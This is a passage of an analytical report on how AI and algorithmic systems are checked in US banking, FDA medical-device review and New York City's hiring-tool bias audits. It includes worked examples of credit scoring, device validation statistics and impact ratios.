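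Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. A later American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, replied that the technology was moving too fast for any fixed framework and that other regulations still applied to banks' use of AI. The reply is right about the law, but novelty is a weak reason for leaving a system out of validation guidance, since in 2011 the agencies had singled out new models as cases where missing evidence called for extra controls.

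Back-testing does not transfer easily from credit models to chatbots. A bank can compare the probability a credit model produces with later defaults, but a chatbot produces text and may answer the same question differently each time. Vendor updates may also change the chatbot, so a validation can be out of date within weeks.

In Bulletin 2026-13, the OCC promised that the agencies would soon publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They had apparently not done so by early December 2026. By June, examiners had already started asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions,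 documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. The same month, state attorneys general pressed Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", which the OCC (2026) defines as what people previously called artificial intelligence, together with its promise and potential. It has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk and independent challenge, and is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems. The OCC tells examiners that a bank may rank these systems by the consequences of failure, the authority it gives them and how much human oversight they have. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore deserve more attention than an advanced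 model that only drafts internal documents.

This is a better basis for deciding what to check than the April exclusion, because it depends on the stakes rather than the technology. But it has little force. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no expectations for banks. According to the firm's summary, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but a bank may adapt how often it validates a system and how independent the validators are. The framework also covers only the banks that the OCC supervises.

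### The reasons owed to a refused borrower

Validation concerns how well a model works across many borrowers. Separately, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses someone credit to give that person specific reasons and identify the principal ones. Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* notes that the lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

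The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) concluded that a lender may therefore break the law merely by using a model whose refusals it can't explain.

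The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation of the law but did not change the Act or the regulation, so lenders must still give specific reasons. In 2023 the bureau had issued another circular, 2023-03, warning lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample form if it was not the real one. That warning follows from the duty to give specific reasons, whether or not the second circular is still in force.

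A lender can be unable to meet this duty even when its model has passed validation. The reasons are easy to calculate with the linear scorer from the start of this report. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and three missed payments scores 600 + 20 − 120 = 500. A typical successful applicant with $60,000 and no missed payments scores 630. Missed payments account for 120 points of the 130-point gap and income for 10, so the missed payments are the principal reason.

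Suppose a neural network gives the same two scores. The bank sends the vendor's server altered versions of the refused application. Removing the missed payments adds 50 points, raising the income adds 20, and making both changes adds 130. The other 60 points come from combining the two changes. If the bank removes the missed payments first, income accounts for the remaining 80 points and looks like the principal reason. If it raises the income first, the missed payments account for 110. The principal reason therefore depends on the method of explanation, even if the model's predictions are excellent.

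Some vendors supply reasons along with each score. The lender remains responsible for what it tells the applicant, so its validators should test the reasons as well as the scores. If a notice lists missed payments as a reason, for example, removing them from the application should raise the score substantially. A reason that fails this test is probably wrong, although one that passes may not be the principal reason.

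## Medical AI: what the US Food and Drug Administration accepts before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A company usually needs the agency's permission before selling AI of this kind, so the outside check comes earlier than in American banking, where banks validate their own models and examiners check the work afterwards. The company runs the tests and writes the documentation, and FDA staff decide whether the evidence is good enough.

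### Three routes to market

The route depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on sale.

| Route | Typical device | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to a device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
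| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical trials |

Most authorised AI devices have gone through the 510(k) pathway. The company names an older device with the same intended use, called the predicate, and compares the two. If the technology differs, the company has to show that the new device is as safe and effective. A company with software that marks possible fractures on X-rays might run it on several hundred stored images that specialists have already read, then compare its accuracy with the predicate's. Some AI devices are cleared without any clinical study.

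De Novo suits AI that does something no cleared device does. The FDA can set special controls for the new type of device, such as particular tests, and other companies can then name the first device as the predicate for their own products. The first company's evidence therefore influences what its competitors have to show. The FDA must also refuse premarket approval if a company's production methods break the agency's quality rules.

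The FDA is still deciding what an AI submission should contain. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft guidance from 2025 with detailed recommendations on risk assessment, data management, performance testing and plans for detecting declines in a model's accuracy during use. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

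### Measured performance without an explanation

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can look similar, and specialists often disagree about the scans. A surgical biopsy may settle the diagnosis but is risky for people with damaged lungs. In 2024 the FDA authorised Fibresolve through its De Novo pathway to aid diagnosis before invasive tests.

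The software is a neural network that processes the whole scan and responds to patterns beyond the textbook signs of IPF. The company had to show how often the software was right, but did not have to explain why a particular scan comes out positive. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used 300 patients from two American centres. Surgical tissue supported the final diagnosis in 94.7% of cases.

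To pass the test, Fibresolve had to flag more than 30% of patients with IPF (sensitivity) and leave more than 80% of the other patients unflagged (specificity). It flagged 34 of the 83 patients with IPF (41%) and left 188 of the other 217 unflagged (87%).

The software missed 49 of 83 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 41%. That is acceptable for its stated use before a biopsy, because a correct positive result may spare a patient surgery, while a patient it misses goes on to the tests they would have had anyway. The software would be useless for ruling out the disease. A negative result is especially weak evidence against early disease, since sensitivity was only 11.8% among patients who still had more than 75% of their expected lung capacity. IMVARIA would need different evidence to sell the same software for screening smokers.

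The quality of such evidence depends on which patients the model is tested on. The FDA advises companies to keep test data separate from training data and, generally, to collect the two at different sites. A model may have learned patterns specific to one hospital's scanners or doctors, so a change of hospital can matter as much as the passage of time does in lending.

### Updating a model after authorisation

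A company that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to go back to the FDA. This is awkward for AI, because companies can improve their models by retraining them on new data. The FDA therefore lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make the changes in it without a new submission. Guidance in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

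- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

The FDA gives the hypothetical example of an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original model's. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases it. If the manufacturer then notices that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, advertising this ability would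 require a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

A company that departs from its plan faces much more serious legal consequences than a bank that ignores the 2026 guidance on models. The departure would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

IMVARIA used such a plan to update Fibresolve. The first version used only the CT scan. The second adds another neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If the breathing measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 test patients, the software uses the first version.

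The new version had to meet the original pass marks and could not be meaningfully worse than the old one. The plan set the margin for this comparison at 10 percentage points. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients and calculated a range of plausible values for the difference between them. The new version passed this comparison if the whole range lay above −10 points.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
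|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, but the improvement is small. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients. Since version 2 gave six more correct answers overall, it was right about eight of those ten. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 11% of the time.

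The margin is also fairly generous. An update that flagged three fewer IPF patients than version 1, instead of three more, would still pass the comparison, with an interval of roughly −9.1 to +1.2. It would probably fail the other requirement, because 31 patients out of 83 is too few to show convincingly that sensitivity is above 30%. The fixed pass marks can therefore rule out an update that the comparison would allow. Comparing each update with the originally authorised version, as IMVARIA did, also prevents a series of slightly worse updates from adding up to a large decline.

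More seriously, IMVARIA tested the update on the same patients it had used to win authorisation. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include company staff, report that none of these patients were in the training data. But a developer that knows how its model did on a test set can make design choices that suit those patients, even without training on them. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. The scans also came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so a new set of recent scans would have been better evidence about today's patients and scanners.

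These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%).

### What hospitals can see

FDA reviewers work from the company's full submission, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device usually has only a short public summary. Of the 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024, it had published its own account of the evidence and its reasoning for 46 (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*).

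Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of these 903 devices (56%), indicated that there had been none for 218, and gave no information for 180. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which covers the same devices, found that fewer than one in ten of the reported studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the test first and then followed new patients. Most of the studies with a stated design used existing records. Such studies are cheaper but can't show how doctors respond to the software.

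The summaries also often omit the test patients' demographics. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 73 (43.5%) had summaries that included the patients' sex, and only 26 (15.5%) had summaries that included their race or ethnicity. The companies may still have collected the missing data, and FDA reviewers may have seen it. But a hospital whose patients are mostly Black can't tell from such a summary whether the company tested a skin-lesion detector on Black patients.

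Recalls give some indication of whether weak evidence before sale leads to trouble later. A recall can mean a correction as well as a removal from the market. Ren and colleagues found 43 recalled devices among the 903, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
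| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, but much of this gap may have other causes. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and some of those recalls may have been unrelated to the AI. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 3.7% for a typical device with a study and 4.9% for one without, with wide margins of error. The adjusted recall rate for devices with no information was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

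*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 60 recalled devices among 950, and about two-fifths of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Early recalls suggest faults that better testing might have caught. A low recall rate is weaker evidence that the other devices work, because a company can't recall a product for errors nobody has noticed. Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the most commonly reported problems concerned how people used the product, and tests on stored scans would not reveal such problems.

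### How opacity brings software under review

Some medical software never goes to the FDA. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis and test results or published guidelines.
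3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Fibresolve fails the first criterion because it reads scans. A program can also count as a device solely because it is too opaque to meet the fourth criterion. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes a tool that reads a patient's records after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider the advice. The tool is still a device because the developer does not adequately disclose which information the tool uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

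The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion with a plain-language account of the method, the data and the results of clinical studies, even if the software is complex or proprietary. They don't have to publish the code or weights. The FDA also recommends giving the doctor relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing data. It is harder to name the variables that mattered when the software is a neural network, because different explanation methods can give different answers, as they did for the refused borrower.

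If a doctor can't review the basis for the advice, the FDA reviews the software, and it can accept good test results in place of an explanation. This division of work is sensible, but a developer can decide for itself that its program meets the four criteria and sell it without any outside check of its accuracy. The arrangement then depends on doctors to question the advice, although the FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much.

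The FDA loosened its reading of the law in a revision published on 6 January 2026 and slightly corrected on 29 January. Under the 2022 text, software that gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease was a device. Software that produces a specific diagnosis or directive still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test therefore does not have to go through review. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, or uses genetic data with no established relevance, remains under FDA oversight.

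The fourth criterion still applies to these programs, so the change does not exempt an opaque risk score. But the FDA has relaxed what it expects developers to disclose. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that developers can now give a more general summary of their method, and expect companies with complex or proprietary algorithms to welcome this. They also note that the FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment, and question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Their concern about risk scores seems right, because a doctor can read a clear summary of how a score works and still have no way of knowing that the score is inaccurate.

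### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records and alerts staff when that risk is high. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although the FDA had not cleared it.

Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University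 of Michigan's hospital.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis.

Part of the gap between the two AUCs probably comes from how Epic defined sepsis and dated its onset. A model can also score well by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. In a later Michigan study (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, which is when an alert is most useful.

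The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had since made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The FDA has also clarified its position. Since 2022 its guidance has listed software that analyses patient records to detect sepsis and alert staff as an example of a device, because staff who receive an urgent alarm have too little time to review the reasons for it. The agency kept this example in 2026. The guidance is not binding and does not mention Epic. In 2024 the FDA authorised a different AI sepsis test, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through De Novo.

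FDA review would not automatically have exposed the weakness of Epic's model. A company can submit impressive figures based on a definition of the disease that favors its model, and reviewers might not notice. A hospital can protect itself by testing the product on its own past cases before relying on it, as bank supervisors long expected banks to do with credit models they bought. The Michigan team found the problem using only the model's scores and the hospital's records.

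### Generative AI and Utah's prescribing pilot

Testing a model on a few hundred known cases works when every case has the same form, such as a CT scan, and the answer is yes or no. But a chatbot that gives medical advice may face almost any question. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA accepted that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual testing. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the alternative the agency is considering, which borrows from how medical authorities examine and license doctors.

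A company would first run the finished product, rather than the underlying language model alone, through standard tests of medical knowledge and safe behaviour. It would then test the product under conditions closer to real care. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists several methods for this, including shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside clinicians without affecting treatment. The amount of testing would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

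The paper also raises the problem of a device maker that builds on another company's language model and can't see inside it. One topic for comment is the use of master files, which let a supplier give the FDA confidential information without showing it to the device maker. This would give the FDA some of the outside-the-box access that the device maker lacks.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. The FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor a statement of the evidence it will expect. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency had received more than 500 comments by November.

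Utah is already trying a version of this exchange. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reported in October that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and that supervision loosens in stages:

| Patients | Physician's role |
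|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

Each stage produces the evidence for giving the system more independence in the next, as with a junior doctor. The evidence comes from the patients the system will serve, which avoids the main weakness of tests on old records. It provides little information about rare errors, since by the rule of three, the rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 0.6% even after 500 patients without one. That rate may be tolerable for acne creams, but it would be far too high for drugs that can kill.

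The number of patients is also a poor reason on its own to relax supervision. If physicians had to correct 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, the system should not move to the next stage merely because it had reached 100 patients. A sound staged approval would set an acceptable error rate in advance, as IMVARIA's plan did for Fibresolve, and return the system to closer supervision if it exceeded that rate. Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but it can't waive federal device law, and the FDA's exemption for decision support does not cover software that makes recommendations directly to patients.

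## Hiring software: New York City's required bias audits

New York City requires a bias audit of the software that employers use to sort job applicants, a narrower check than the accuracy reviews carried out by bank validators and the FDA. An independent auditor compares how often the software favours applicants of different sexes and races, and the employer publishes the figures. The city council passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the world's first law to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

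### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. Software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply is exempt, because those people have not applied yet. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) collects the law, the DCWP's 2023 rule and its guidance for employers.

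The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rule, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the software's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision

This test can produce odd results. An employer that gives a résumé score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% does not need an audit. If the employer splits the 60% equally between an interview and a written exam, it needs an audit because the score outweighs each of them.

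The employer or employment agency is responsible for the audit, although most employers lease their software from a vendor. The vendor may arrange an audit, and several customers may share it. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The DCWP does not approve auditors. Since the employer or vendor usually hires the auditor, the audit is a second-party review.

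An employer may use a hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Before using it, the employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it started using the tool. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting another selection process, but does not have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

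### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the software selects 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 800 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for each combination of race and sex, such as Hispanic women.

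Some tools give every applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In one of the City of New York's worked examples, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median for "culture fit", which gives women a ratio of 0.82.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The 0.75 in the first example would fall short, and the software would have to select 16 more women to reach 0.8. Under Local Law 144, the employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the software. According to the DCWP's guidance, the law requires no action in response to a bad result, though employers must still obey other laws against discrimination.

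The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and it works badly for small groups. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. Comparing many groups makes a low ratio more likely to occur by chance. If a fair tool gave every applicant a 50% chance of selection, and each of the 14 combinations of race and sex had 50 applicants, the highest group rate would typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, a ratio of roughly 0.6.

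The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, auditors left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Omitting them is reasonable in any one audit, but it means the same groups may go unchecked every year.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure accuracy. A program that gave applicants random scores would do well on average, because it would treat every group alike, but it would be useless for choosing staff. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the more basic question under civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. A bank's validators would start with much the same question. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission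 (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law.

The required audit also does not cover age or disability. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, against a company whose system automatically rejected older applicants. The ratios for sex and race would not have revealed this. They also do not show why a gap exists. A ratio of 0.75 for women might arise because the software penalises career breaks, or because a smaller share of women than men who applied had a required licence.

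For scored tools, the median may be far from the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, and the ratio is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues warned about this kind of failure in *Local Law 144* (2023), before enforcement began. They worked at Holistic AI, a firm that now carries out many of the audits.

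Pooled data can hide an employer's own results. An employer may rely on a shared audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool, and the companies need not be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose two employers share an audit:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.40 |
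| Pooled | 600 of 1,200 | 540 of 1,200 | 0.90 |

Employer B can publish the 0.90. The same thing can happen when one employer combines several kinds of job. In June 2026, Dunham reported on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Employers and vendors had published these audits in 44 reports. The researchers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Several companies' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analysis.

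Missing data are an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The DCWP does not let auditors infer race or sex, for instance from names, so they leave these people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are unknown and all of them might belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

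selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

In the city's own example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the selection rate for Black applicants is 0.84 times the rate for white applicants. The race or sex of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all.

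Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme. Under them, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law does not require. If the tool had selected 120 of the 250 unknown applicants in the city's example, the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63.

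An employer without enough real data may use test data instead, as happened in 16% of the reports. The DCWP sets no standard for such data. At least one auditor used a random-number function to generate the applicants' scores, so the resulting ratios contained no information about the software.

### How many employers posted an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the findings and asked the employers to correct any errors.

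The students found audit reports from 18 employers and applicant notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also over-represents professional jobs.

The study can't show that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, or may have decided that its software has too little influence on the decision to require an audit. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

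Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. At $1,500 a day, a year of violations would cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the people suing. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, as would be expected if employers withheld bad results.

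The later, larger collection is less one-sided. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they collected, so many employers do publish unflattering figures. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Some probably reflect small groups rather than biased software. The two studies' figures also measure different things, since an audit with dozens of ratios is included in the 53% even if only one is below 0.8.

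### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting, reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DCI carries out many of these audits itself. DCWP staff had not used the agency's own enforcement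 workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither review could find employers that should have published one and had not. The DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

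Relying on complaints works poorly for this law, even when complaints reach the DCWP, because rejected applicants seldom know what software the employer used or how much it affected the decision. Wright and colleagues interpreted the law as not allowing the DCWP to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office concluded that the agency could do so but rarely did.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, check that audits are renewed each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined the measures most likely to reach employers that had posted nothing. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process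 for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

The agency has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive leader. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months of Commissioner Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The city council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The audit rules have not changed. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

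### Whether a narrow audit is worth having

Employers can fairly object that they must buy an audit that has no accepted standard. The city's rule specifies the impact ratio and little else. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, auditors must decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rule also doesn't specify whether they should audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

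Auditors also calculate impact ratios differently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, because it compares each group with the most-selected group. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. An employer that publishes a poor ratio therefore takes a legal risk without knowing whether another auditor would have calculated the same ratio.

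Some auditors have proposed a standard that covers more than the ratios. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds criteria for governance and risk assessment, on the grounds that mathematical measures alone can't prevent discrimination. Under such a standard, an auditor might check who at the company reads the results and who can withdraw the tool.

Critics argue that the audits are becoming a ritual, in which companies buy a certificate and change nothing. There is evidence for this in some audits, but not all. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Another audit, based entirely on test data, displayed every result in green. However, three-quarters of the reports used data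 from real applicants, and the audits produced many ratios below 0.8, which would be unlikely if they were purely a ritual.

The best argument for the law is that a narrow published measure is better than none. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* stressed that employers would have to account for how their software treats the actual population of job seekers. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it may do the most good by making employers measure their tools' results and discuss whether they need the tools at all. One company told them it had stopped using such software for its New York jobs. Publication also allowed outsiders to discover the random scores and the impossible ratios. Employers that rely on human recruiters publish no comparable figures, so applicants can't tell whether avoiding the software would help them.

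This argument is convincing when the ratio describes the employer's own applicants and the cut-off it actually uses. It fails for an audit built on random numbers, which is worse than no audit because it may reassure people. Several inexpensive changes would help. Employers could report their own results alongside the pooled ones, and auditors could test the cut-offs in use. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep all the audits on a public website. Registration alone would not expose employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt. To cover those employers, Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, no matter how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

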